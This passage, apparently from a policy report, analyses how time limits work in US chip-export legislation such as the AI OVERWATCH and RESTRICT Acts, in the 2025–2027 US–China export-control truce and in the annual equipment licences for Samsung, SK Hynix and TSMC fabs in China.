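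In the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), the lock's 24 months begin only when the Commerce Secretary sends Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", and the bill sets no deadline for that report. Until 14 days after Congress receives it, the department must refuse every licence to export covered chips to China and the other listed countries. The bill also cancels the licences already issued. An administration that wanted to sell H200s would therefore have a reason to write the report quickly, but one opposed to the sales could keep both the licensing freeze and the lock in place by never finishing it.

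The report would have to cover some of the facts that a later decision should depend on, including how many advanced chips China makes and whether the country would slow its own chip programme if it could buy American chips. That is close to Gersen's argument for deciding in stages. But Congress would receive the first report at the start of the lock, and the department would have to re-examine the evidence and update the report only if it wanted to change the numbers.

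While in force, fixed thresholds can also restrict a less powerful chip more than a more powerful one. The AI OVERWATCH Act bans licences for any data-centre chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more, which covers Blackwell but not the H200. For chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the limit falls to 4,800. Khawam explains that the lower limit is meant to stop manufacturers from designing chips just below the threshold, as Nvidia did with the earlier H20. Under these two limits, the department could license an H200, which has a TPP of 15,800, but would have to refuse a new chip with a TPP of 10,000.

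### What happens when a ban expires

If the RESTRICT Act became law and then expired, Chinese companies would still need a licence to buy advanced American chips. Its sunset clause ends only the section that the bill adds to the permanent export control law of 2018. The rest of that law would remain, as would the regulations that put chips on the control list. The licence requirement would also remain after H.R. 5022 expired, because that bill would expire in full but does not change the older rules.

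Expiry would restore the Commerce Department's power to approve sales to Chinese buyers. The department could still refuse every application, approve some, or rewrite its policy without asking Congress.

The government has used that discretion in very different ways over the past two years. The Trump administration banned sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again a few months later. In December it said it would permit sales of the much more powerful H200. A January 2026 rule replaced the presumption that the department would deny H200 licences with case-by-case review, and capped shipments at half of each chip's American sales. Khawam calculates that this would let China acquire nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what its own factories were expected to make in 2026.

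Permission did not lead to steady trade either. Beijing told its technology companies to pause orders and later gave conditional approvals. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China by December 2026.

When the Export Administration Act lapsed, presidents used emergency powers to keep the same controls. If this law expired, the controls would instead depend on the judgement of whichever administration was in office. Little would change under an administration that favoured the ban. One that wanted to allow sales could wait for the law to expire, while the ban's supporters would need to pass a renewal that the president might veto.

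The RESTRICT Act's five-year limit matters to other importing states for a different reason. The bill would require licences for chips going to a wider group of countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, but would exempt chips that approved American companies continue to own and control. The licence requirement and the exemption would expire together, and whatever rules the Commerce Department had at that time would apply. The owner of a data centre built in reliance on the exemption could lose it before repaying the loan.

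The AI OVERWATCH Act would exempt chips that remain under the control of a "trusted" American company from the department's existing licence rules. The exemption would have no end date and would apply everywhere except Macau, Hong Kong and countries under a US arms embargo. To qualify, a company would have to install at least half of its total computing power in the United States, limit ownership from countries of concern to 10%, and undergo annual audits or attest to its compliance. The department would also have to consider extending the exemption to allied countries. Because the exemption would belong to the American company, a South-East Asian government that wanted its own companies to own the chips would not benefit directly.

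### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for more than half a century, so members often attach proposals to it that might not pass alone. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to two in January 2026, and the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, offered the text as an amendment to the House defence bill in June. In July, the three main chip proposals went into a package of amendments for the Senate bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's had got only as far as the Armed Services Committee.

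Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last committee chairman holding up the measures. He first signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures, and that Congress was expected to release the agreed bill within days. The text was still unpublished on 4 December.

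The package has three parts. The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and would now also cover Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require companies to track chips abroad by location or inventory. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and would give allied supplier states 150 days to align their own controls.

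It is unclear whether the 18 months are how long the ban lasts or how long its thresholds are locked. The April version banned the most powerful chips with no end date and locked only the thresholds, for 24 months after the strategy report. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, described the July amendment as shortening the ban "from two years to 18 months". The two years look very much like the earlier 24-month lock. If so, negotiators may have shortened the lock to 18 months, as in the House bill of December 2025, and reporters may be calling the lock a ban. The phrase "at least 18 months" fits that reading.

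*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from the office of Senator Jim Banks, the Senate sponsor, describes the measure differently, as affirming President Trump's existing prohibition and extending it for 18 months. That sounds more like an expiry date, after which the prohibition would again be a matter of policy.

When the 18 months end, officials who want to sell Blackwell chips have to act if the period is a lock, while the ban's supporters have to act if it is an expiry date. The department could approve sales after that in either case, but under a lock it might first have to meet the conditions in the April text, including the one on national security.

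The change from 24 to 18 months also matters because of when the presidential term ends. If Trump signed the bill at the end of December 2026 and the period started that day, 24 months would end about three weeks before his term does, on 20 January 2029. Eighteen months would end at the end of June 2028, leaving his administration almost seven months to change the policy. If the period started with the strategy report instead, both dates would be later by however long the report took.

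An expiry in mid-2028 would also make the ban awkward to renew. Congress usually finishes the defence bill in December, so supporters would have to extend the ban in the December 2027 bill, half a year early, or pass a separate law during the 2028 election campaign.

### Arguments over how long a ban should last

Supporters mostly argue for putting the ban into law and have said little in public about why it should last 18 months. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a Washington security think tank, says the bill would codify Trump's own prohibition and keep American companies from having to wait behind Chinese customers for scarce chips. Banks likewise presents it as reinforcing the president's policy. This framing makes it harder for the White House to object, but it doesn't explain why a policy the president already follows needs a law. The most plausible answer is that supporters expect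 him to change it, and the reversals on the H20 and H200 give them good reason to.

A short term may have helped win over the remaining sceptics, but the only step in the bill's progress that fits this explanation is the cut from two years to 18 months as it entered the Senate package. The earlier history does not fit it. Of the four bills in the table, the two with true sunset clauses came from House Democrats and did not advance, while the AI OVERWATCH Act, which had no end date, easily passed its committee. These outcomes probably depended much more on Democrats being the minority party and Mast chairing the committee than on the clauses.

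Khawam makes the best case against a long statutory ban. He argues that a prohibition reflects how Congress assessed the threat at one political moment, and that inertia can keep it in force after the reasons for it have gone. He would rather put the most powerful chips under the same notice procedure as the H200, without an emergency waiver. He thinks the Arms Export Control Act has lasted 50 years partly because it sets a process rather than an outcome. He also warns that a ban timed to come up for revision as the administration leaves office signals distrust and invites resistance.

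In the defence act for fiscal 1999, Congress reclassified commercial satellites as defence articles and moved control of their export from the Commerce Department to the State Department, after concerns about technology reaching China. Congress did not restore the president's power to reclassify them until January 2013. A sunset clause would have forced a vote sooner, though Congress might have kept the rule anyway.

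He acknowledges that his preferred alternative, a notice procedure, works only if the executive takes Congress's objections seriously. Otherwise, an administration could approve Blackwell sales whenever it liked. A ban, even a temporary one, gives members of Congress who distrust the Commerce Department more certainty than a permanent notice requirement.

The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, opposed the bill in early 2026 and endorsed a description of it as an attack on presidential authority. He defended selling chips by arguing that bans help Chinese suppliers such as Huawei and Cambricon win customers. That argument should grow stronger the longer a ban lasts, since a company that has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips has less reason to switch back. Eighteen months is long enough for some customers to do this. However, Chinese supply is limited. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy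 national security adviser, told Congress that China cannot make advanced chips at scale, so many of those customers might have no Chinese chips to switch to.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also opposed the bill. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House persuaded Congress to drop an earlier proposal by Banks that would have made chipmakers serve American customers first. Nvidia would lose little current revenue from the ban, because it already cannot sell the covered chips to China. Faisal reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in its latest quarter and has told investors to expect no Chinese revenue. It could lose more later, because the ban would also cover new generations of chips as they came out. ASML's concern is more immediate, because it expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China. Negotiators softened the MATCH Act so that ASML could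 still service restricted machines there with American permission.

Beijing has objected to the measures as a whole, without distinguishing between a temporary ban and a permanent one. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes the embassy spokesman Liu Chang, who accused the United States of politicising trade and technology and called on it to stop "blocking and hobbling" Chinese companies. An end date would not resolve that complaint, because the same department could still refuse the same licences after the measures expired.

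Chinese officials also have little reason to plan around an American expiry date. Wei Shaojun, a leader of China's semiconductor industry association, told state media in January that China was importing Nvidia chips to catch up, and that the imports would not weaken its determination to innovate independently. Some American analysts think Beijing hesitated over the H20 and H200 to press for better chips. If they are right, a known expiry date could encourage China to hold out for Blackwell chips in 2028. China would build up its own production in either case.

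## The dated US–China suspensions of export controls, 2025 to 2027

In November 2025 the United States and China each suspended some of their newest export controls for a year. The end dates applied to the suspensions, not the controls, so the controls would return unless both governments acted again. In November 2026 they extended the suspensions by only two months, and most now end on 10 January 2027.

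### The controls of autumn 2025

The American measure concerned the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. A subsidiary that was legally separate from a listed company used to escape these restrictions unless BIS listed it too, and BIS worried that listed companies were creating new firms to evade the rules. Under the Affiliates Rule, published in the Federal Register (2025) and in force from 29 September 2025, the restrictions apply automatically to any company that is at least 50% owned by listed companies. Holdings are added together, so the rule covers a firm if one listed company owns 30% of it and another owns 25%. The rule also covers indirect ownership, so if a listed company owns half of a second company, which owns half of a third, the restrictions apply to both.

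Exporters therefore have to find out who owns their customers, and they are liable even for an honest mistake. An affiliate can ask for relief, but the officials who run the list can add a name by majority vote and need a unanimous vote to remove or modify an entry.

Ten days later, on 9 October, China announced controls of its own. Of the six announcements relevant here, four covered superhard materials, lithium batteries, graphite for battery anodes, and rare-earth equipment and materials, according to CGTN's *Chinese commerce ministry suspends some export control measures announced on October 9* (2025). Rare earths are 17 metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, and China refines more than 90% of the world's supply. The new controls added holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), which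 cites S&P Global. A fifth announcement restricted rare-earth technology.

The sixth, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), covered goods made outside China. From 1 December 2025, a foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain magnets, parts containing those magnets, or sputtering targets (material that chipmakers use to deposit thin films on wafers) if specified Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the item's value. A $1,000 component with $1 of Chinese dysprosium in its magnet would have needed a licence even if it was shipped from South Korea to Germany. Chinese officials would in principle have refused applications for military users, for companies on China's own restricted lists, and for subsidiaries at least 50% owned by those companies. They would have decided case by case on items for making chips at 14 nanometres or below and for AI research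 with potential military uses.

Jones Day's *China imposes extraterritorial export control measures over rare earth items* (2025) describes these as China's first export controls on foreign-made rare-earth items and compares them to American rules that cover foreign goods with American content or technology. China's 50% clause also resembles the Affiliates Rule. The timing suggests retaliation, although officials had probably been drafting rules this detailed for some time.

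China suspended all six announcements on 7 November, before most of the controls in them had taken effect. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the restrictions on rare-earth mining technology and on Chinese-made items applied immediately, but the rules on foreign-made goods were due to start in December and the others on 8 November. The Affiliates Rule had applied for six weeks when BIS suspended it on 10 November. Both governments therefore mostly had to guess at the effects of the controls they were bargaining over.

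### What the truce suspended

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had settled the terms in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025, after Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all Chinese goods. The United States agreed to lower tariffs in return for Chinese action on fentanyl ingredients, renewed soybean purchases and a pause in China's rare-earth controls, according to *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026). Each side also suspended other measures, including port fees on the other's ships.

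The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) removed the Affiliates Rule until 9 November 2026 and restored it from the following day, "extending indefinitely". The agency wrote the restoring amendments into the same document, so the rule would have returned without further action. China's notice of 7 November, *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025), suspends the six announcements until 10 November 2026 in a single sentence. It does not specify what happens next, but the announcements themselves have no end date.

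Both governments left their older and more important controls in place.

| Control | Status under the truce | First end date of suspension | New end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | Suspended | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's six announcements of October 2025 | Suspended | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Suspended | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |
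| China's ban on dual-use exports to American military users | In force | None | None |
| China's licences for seven other rare earths and magnets, from April 2025 | In force | None | None |
| US restrictions on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China, from 2022 | In force | None | None |

Since April 2025, exporters in China have needed a licence for each sale of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in the strongest magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. Notice 61 added a licence requirement for manufacturers abroad that sell products containing the same seven elements. The truce suspended only the Notice 61 requirement. A magnet maker in Japan can therefore sell its magnets without a Chinese licence, but its supplier in China still needs one to export the dysprosium.

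Suspending an export ban can still leave an ordinary licence requirement in place. In April 2025 China banned all dual-use exports to 16 American organisations, and it has since suspended the ban. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), exporters must still apply to the ministry, which grants licences to those that meet its requirements.

### The first renewal

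Substantive talks on the renewal began on 20 September 2026, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent called the meeting successful, according to Reuters (*Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). The next day, the *Financial Times* reported that the two sides had not agreed on an extension, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ (*СМИ*, 2026).

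They agreed within two days. On 23 September, as Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit, Bessent announced that the truce would run until 10 January. According to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), Bessent said he had met He "to see if we could do a bigger deal", but did not commit to finishing one by the new date. Bessent also said China was on course to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but was behind on other American farm goods. Markets had expected a renewal of six or twelve months, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美中稀土貿易休戰僅延長兩月 供應鏈長期不確定性浮現* (2026).

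The summit added little on export controls. MercoPress' *Trump and Xi end the state visit with the trade truce extended* (2026) reports no progress on rare earths or advanced chips. The leaders did agree to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, to trade in coal, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. China confirmed the extension on 28 September. According to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026), its commerce ministry said the two months would let both sides assess how well they were carrying out the existing deal.

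Companies then waited more than five weeks for the legal texts:

- On Thursday 5 November BIS filed *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which moved the end date from 9 November to 10 January and took effect on the 9th.
- On Friday 6 November He held a video call with Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. Greer's office extended its suspension of port fees the same day.
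- On Monday 9 November, a day before its own suspension ran out, China extended it to 10 January. Global Trade Alert's *China* identifies the legal act as Announcement 58 of 2026. China also extended its suspensions of a 24% tariff, port fees and the restrictions on listed American companies, as Ma (2026), in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, reports.

The package left out gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. The suspension of controls on those materials had a separate end date, 27 November. On 16 November, the United States announced its new chip rule for four South-East Asian countries and Brazil, and China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction".

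Trump and Xi met three days later at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. They reached no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions a plan to draw up an "action plan" for stable relations. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) notes that the two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

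On 24 November 2026 China extended the remaining suspension for the period from 28 November to 27 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under the commerce ministry, as saying that China's clear signals let companies anticipate changes in supply, though companies had three days' notice of this extension. The January dates were still in place at the start of December.

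### How buyers and third countries fared

In the 11 months after the Busan deal, American imports of rare-earth compounds and metals from China averaged 19.3 tonnes a month, down 75% from 76.8 tonnes before the deal. The figures come from 商傳媒's *美中稀土停火協議展延兩個月 美進口量驟降七成五曝斷鏈風險* (2026), which draws on foreign press reports and does not date the earlier average. The fall does not show the deadline's effect, because the October 2025 controls were suspended for all but the first days of those 11 months and can hardly have caused it directly. The April 2025 licences are a more likely cause. American buyers may also have been running down old stocks or buying from elsewhere.

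The same figures show no sign that American buyers were stockpiling before November 2026, which would have pushed imports up. An 11-month average could still hide a rush in the last few weeks, and buyers would have needed licences to stockpile dysprosium. Buyers did have an incentive to stockpile. In October 2025 Project Blue's *China's Ministry of Commerce announces enhanced export controls on rare earths* forecast that customers would hurry to buy in the month before the controls began and that prices outside China would rise well above Chinese ones. China then suspended the controls a day before most of them were to start, so the forecast of what would happen once they took effect could not be tested.

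For car makers short of magnets, the speed at which the ministry issued licences mattered more than the suspension's end date. China's total rare-earth exports plunged in April and May 2025, after the licence requirement for the seven elements came in, and the disruption threatened factories in the United States and Europe. Exports recovered from June, following agreements with both, and the year's total of 62,585 tonnes was the highest since 2014, according to SunSirs (2026). Most of that tonnage was probably in elements that China does not restrict, so the total is at best a rough guide to the effect of the controls. But the recovery began five months before the truce set any end dates, and the April controls stayed in force throughout.

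The deadline has a clearer effect on planning. Two months is long enough to ship goods already on order, but far too short for anyone deciding whether to build a refinery. Market analysts cited by Ma expected the extension to steady export orders for the last quarter of 2026. The mining analyst Chris Berry told reporters that Western countries would have to build alternative capacity almost from scratch, and that the United States could not be ready by any of the deadlines. Zoe Oysul of SAFE, an American non-profit group, warned manufacturers not to let the pause slow their search for other suppliers. Evidence of how the November date changed companies' behaviour is harder to find than such advice. Firms such as Australia's Lynas were already expanding supply outside China, and the April controls had given their customers enough reason to seek it.

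Third countries have the weakest position. China's suspension of the October announcements applies to all destinations, so a German or Japanese manufacturer benefits from it, but its length depends on a negotiation that neither Germany nor Japan attends. The South Korean shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean likewise could do nothing to lengthen the one-year suspension, granted in November 2025, of China's countermeasures against five of its American-related subsidiaries. China's Ministry of Commerce (2025) opens its *Decision on Suspending the Implementation of Countermeasures Against Five U.S.-Related Subsidiaries* by giving the reason, which is that the United States had suspended its own measures against Chinese shipping for a year.

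The truce has not made either government more lenient towards other countries. In February 2026 China put 20 Japanese organisations, including Subaru, on a watch list because it could not verify who was using its dual-use exports, Global Times reported. The American chip rule of November affected five countries that were not part of the truce.

### Restraint or leverage

The short terms arguably restrained both sides. Neither let any of these export-control suspensions lapse in November 2026. The best evidence is the gallium extension, because China renewed that suspension after the American chip rule, when it could have retaliated by doing nothing for another few days. Song Guoyou, a Chinese scholar of the United States quoted by Ma, sees the renewals as proof that both sides keep their commitments.

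The stronger claim that the deadlines keep the two governments talking is less convincing. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, six months before anything was due to expire, and the Shenzhen and Miami meetings follow the APEC and G20 calendars. Each government is also holding back only the measures it has already suspended. The United States, for example, introduced its chip rule a week after renewing the suspension of the Affiliates Rule.

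The evidence that the controls have become bargaining chips is more direct. In September 2025 BIS wrote that national security required the Affiliates Rule or a stricter one. Six weeks later it suspended the rule and committed to keep evaluating the security interests involved. BIS reported no result from that evaluation when it extended the suspension in 2026. It had received 29 public comments on the rule, but in both suspensions it put off considering them until some future rulemaking. Gersen expects officials to learn from a temporary measure, but the extension followed the trade talks, and Bessent discussed soybeans when he announced it.

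China also cited national security to justify Notice 61, and it lifted and extended its measures in step with American ones. Chinese experts urged Washington in November to stop using new restrictions as leverage, though China's own suspended controls serve the same purpose.

Scott Kennedy of CSIS told *Fortune* that the main issue between the leaders was now what it would take to extend the truce beyond January, and that they might negotiate up to the deadline. Talks on the first renewal did not run that late, since the politicians agreed seven weeks ahead and only the paperwork was late, but the January deadline leaves less time. Kennedy also thinks the dispute has shifted from tariffs to export controls. One reason may be that the tariffs have become a weaker threat. China's tariff commission noted that the American duties imposed under IEEPA had been ruled invalid and that Washington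 planned to replace them under another law.

If Berry is right that the United States has no substitute ready, it probably has more to lose from a lapse in the short run, and so more to concede. BIS estimated that suspending the Affiliates Rule would save only 245 licence applications a year. That figure understates what the rule would cost Chinese companies, because it leaves out the cost of checking ownership and the sales that exporters would abandon, but it does not suggest a threat on the scale of a rare-earth shortage. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports analysts' view that Trump has gained little from the year's three summits while Xi's position has improved. Trump may also have less to offer in January if Congress passes its chip measures.

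China's advantage should shrink as other countries build refineries. This gives Beijing a reason to strike a lasting bargain sooner and Washington a reason to want long suspensions. The United States most needs time that investors can rely on, and a run of two-month extensions provides very little of it.

Both governments would have this leverage even without the end dates, because either could cut its suspension short at any time, and BIS can do so without notice or public comment. But if the suspensions were open-ended, one side would have to decide openly to break the truce. The end dates allow the controls to return simply because talks drift, an official misses a filing, or each side waits for the other to move first. The second reading therefore fits the evidence better: each side is restrained mostly by fear of the other's controls, and the short terms mainly add occasions for making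 requests.

If the January talks fail, the Affiliates Rule and the October 2025 announcements return at almost the same time, and the rules on foreign-made goods apply for the first time. The suspension of the gallium ban runs for another 17 days, which would leave China with one more concession to offer or withdraw. The United States has no export-control suspension that lasts as long.

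## Dated permissions for chip factories and chip-buying countries

Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan run chip factories in China that depend on American equipment. Since 2022 the United States has let them import it under one-year waivers, then under a permission with no end date, and now under annual licences. Unlike the two governments in the US–China truce, the companies have no export controls to threaten in return.

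### One-year waivers, 2022 to 2023

The companies needed permission because of rules that BIS announced on 7 October 2022 in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The rules restricted equipment for making advanced processors, DRAM (a computer's working memory) and NAND flash (memory that keeps data when the power is off). Jeong and Hwang report in *US to allow Samsung, SK Hynix to import to China* (2022) that Samsung made well over a third of its NAND at its plant in Xi'an, and SK Hynix made 40–50% of its DRAM at its plant in Wuxi.

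Within days the Commerce Department told the companies that the new licence requirement would not apply to them for a year. According to The Korea Times' *SK hynix exempted from US export controls for 1 year* (2022), SK Hynix said it could do whatever was "necessary to maintain current production". Kim and Jeong's *Hynix's Dalian in China and TSMC's Nanjing Factory Also* reports the same terms for TSMC's Nanjing plant and for a NAND plant in Dalian that SK Hynix was buying from Intel for $9 billion. SK Hynix had paid the first $7 billion ten months earlier.

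One of Kim and Jeong's sources called the waiver a stopgap until Washington had a long-term plan, and said that without it many of the factories' machines would have lost their support staff. Equipment makers were already withdrawing engineers from YMTC, a Chinese memory-chip maker without a waiver. A lapse could therefore have disrupted production long before the machines wore out.

The waivers did not lapse, but their approaching expiry seems to have discouraged investment anyway. Kim and Oh (2023), in *Samsung, SK granted indefinite US waiver on chip gear supplies to China*, report that both Korean companies halted new investment in China while they waited for Washington's decision. Yet in June 2023 the head of BIS, Alan Estevez, had told industry officials that the waivers would be extended, according to Asia Economy's *US Extends Waiver on Semiconductor Export Controls to China*. Memory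 prices were also low that year, which would have discouraged investment under any terms.

### A permission with no end date

South Korea's government wanted more predictable terms, and from at least May 2023 its officials and the Commerce Department were discussing separate equipment standards for non-Chinese chipmakers. On 9 October, two days before the waivers were due to end, presidential secretary Choi Sang-mok announced that the United States had approved the Korean plants as "validated end-users" (VEUs). He said this resolved the companies' "most significant trade issue" (The Korea Times, 2023) and had greatly eased uncertainty about their operations and investment in China.

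BIS created the VEU programme in 2007. A company that passes a security review can receive approved items under a general authorisation, so its suppliers do not need a licence for each sale. In return, the company must use the items only for civilian purposes, get American approval of its customers, protect the technology and keep records, according to BIS's *Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership* (2023).

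Samsung had held a narrower form of this status since 2013 and SK Hynix since 2010. The new rule (Federal Register, 2023) let Samsung and SK Hynix receive almost anything they needed to make NAND in Xi'an and DRAM in Wuxi, respectively. It excluded extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, the most advanced tools for printing circuits. The entries had no end date, and Korean newspapers described the permission as indefinite.

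VEU status was also easy to withdraw. A committee of officials from the State, Defense, Energy and Commerce Departments could remove a company from the list. TSMC, whose Nanjing plant also had VEU status, warned investors in its annual report that the US government could revoke the exemption at any time, as heise's *Fab in China* notes.

The companies still faced limits on what they could build, even with the permission. Under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, a company that accepts a subsidy may not expand its advanced chip output in China by more than 5% over ten years. Kim and Oh report that analysts expected both Korean companies to cut their Chinese investment gradually, despite the new status.

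### Withdrawal with 120 days to adjust

On 29 August 2025 BIS announced that it was ending VEU status for Samsung, SK Hynix and the Dalian plant. It objected in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) that no American-owned factory in China had the same privilege. It did not accuse the companies of misusing the equipment. The companies had 120 days from the rule's publication to obtain licences. BIS said it intended to grant licences for running their existing factories, but not for expanding capacity or upgrading technology.

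The wider permission had lasted about 26 months. BIS removed the companies' entries, so they also lost the narrower status they had held for more than a decade. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) notes that the agency did not have to give advance notice or take public comments. BIS expected the change to produce 1,000 more licence applications a year and 495 hours of extra paperwork. That is just under half an hour per application, roughly the time needed to fill in the form. The estimate leaves out any losses from delays or refusals.

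Samsung and SK Hynix declined to comment to Export Compliance Daily (*BIS Says VEU Program Is 'Loophole,' Plans to Delist Samsung, SK Hynix*, 2025). TSMC was then notified that its own VEU status would end on the same day, 31 December. It said it was talking to the US government and remained committed to keeping its Nanjing plant running (Fortune, 2025). Its shares fell by as much as 1.3%, and those of the Japanese equipment maker Tokyo Electron fell by about 2%. The mild reaction is unsurprising, since Nanjing brought in only about 2.4% of TSMC's revenue in 2024. The Korean companies had far more of their production in China.

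### Annual licences for 2026 and the talks on 2027

The United States granted annual licences just before the old status ended. The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* reported that Samsung and SK Hynix had received licences for the year, and that one source called annual approval a new system. TSMC confirmed that it had one too. *US grants annual approval to TSMC for chipmaking tool exports to China* (Jin and Lee, 2025) reported TSMC's statement that its licence covered controlled items from all its suppliers without individual applications and ensured "uninterrupted fab operations".

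The annual licences therefore kept much of the convenience of VEU status. The companies lost more through restrictions on what they could import. Nam (2026) explains in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* that the licences limit quantities and exclude equipment for upgrades or expansion.

In early November 2026, SK Hynix was still negotiating its licence for 2027, with less than two months left on the current one. It was also asking for American equipment to fill an empty cleanroom at Dalian, which the annual licence did not cover. The company argued that this was not an expansion because the building already existed. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), a Reuters report, describes nearly ten meetings with the Commerce Department since late August. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler maintained that the United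 States did not want more American tools going to China for upgrades or expansion, but the department had not formally refused.

SK Hynix could offer investment in the United States in return. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, was planning to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in New York state, and the company said extra output from Dalian would help pay for them. Solidigm said publicly that it had not decided where to build. A federal tax credit for such investment was due to expire at the end of the year, so both sides had a reason to settle before then.

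This gives both sides leverage, but it is not clear evidence of brinkmanship over the renewal. Dalian's maintenance and expansion licences are separate, and Reuters did not report any threat to withhold the maintenance licence to win concessions on expansion. Still, a company that needs the same officials to approve its existing plant every winter is in a weak position to press them on anything else. Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, argues that Washington risks burdening the companies whose investment and cooperation it needs. Chinese state media made a similar point when they urged Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure.

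Congress may add another condition through the MATCH Act, which would restrict chipmaking equipment. 고 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동*, reports that the Act's effect on Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China will depend on the exemptions. The restrictions could help both companies in the long run by slowing their Chinese competitors, CXMT and YMTC.

### One year against the life of a factory

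A chip factory takes years to recover its cost, so a one-year licence covers only a small part of the period that matters to an investor. Suppose that new equipment costs 100, earns 20 a year after running costs, and lasts ten years. If permission is guaranteed for all ten years, the equipment recovers its cost in five and earns 200 in total. If only the first year is certain, each later renewal has a 90% chance, and a refusal ends all income, expected earnings fall to about 130. If each renewal has an 80% chance, they fall to about 89, which is less than the equipment cost.

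These figures exaggerate the danger to the existing plants, because BIS has said it intends to keep licensing their operation, and a factory that was refused new parts would not stop immediately. The calculation applies better to upgrades, because a memory plant that cannot upgrade falls behind its competitors within a few years, even if it always gets its maintenance licence.

Contrary to this reasoning, the evidence suggests that the companies did not invest less in China after they lost VEU status. Samsung put 465 billion won into Xi'an in 2025 and SK Hynix just over 1 trillion won into Wuxi and Dalian, together roughly $1 billion, according to an East Asia Forum article summarised by the Chinese news site Guancha. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, August 2026) reported that both were raising equipment spending at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027, although their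 access to Western tools had become less predictable.

Demand is the most likely explanation. The AI boom has created a shortage of memory chips, and South Korea's semiconductor exports in June 2026 were almost three times as high as a year earlier. When an investment pays back quickly, the owner depends on fewer renewals. The companies may also be buying equipment while they still can, which would make a short permission appear to encourage investment. In 2023, when demand was weak, they stopped investing under the same one-year horizon.

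Upgrades are harder to reconcile with BIS's stated policy of not licensing them. Samsung told Reuters that it was modernising its plant in close contact with Washington, according to Коммерсантъ's *Reuters* (2026). Officials may be reading "upgrade" narrowly, or the companies may be using equipment that American rules do not cover. Both companies are at least preparing to use such equipment. The Thai news outlet bangkokbiznews (2026) reports that they have been testing Chinese tools, which cost 20–30% less than Western ones, in case the United States tightens its controls on exports and servicing. If the tests succeed, uncertainty about American permission will have brought customers to the Chinese equipment industry, which the controls are meant to hold back.

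The East Asia Forum article says that annual approval has not restored the stability the companies had under VEU status. That is fair, but VEU status was less stable than it seemed. The one-year waivers ran their full term and led to a better arrangement, while VEU status, which had no end date, was ended on four months' notice. An investor in 2024 who read "indefinite" as "permanent" would have made a worse forecast than one who considered what a new president might do.

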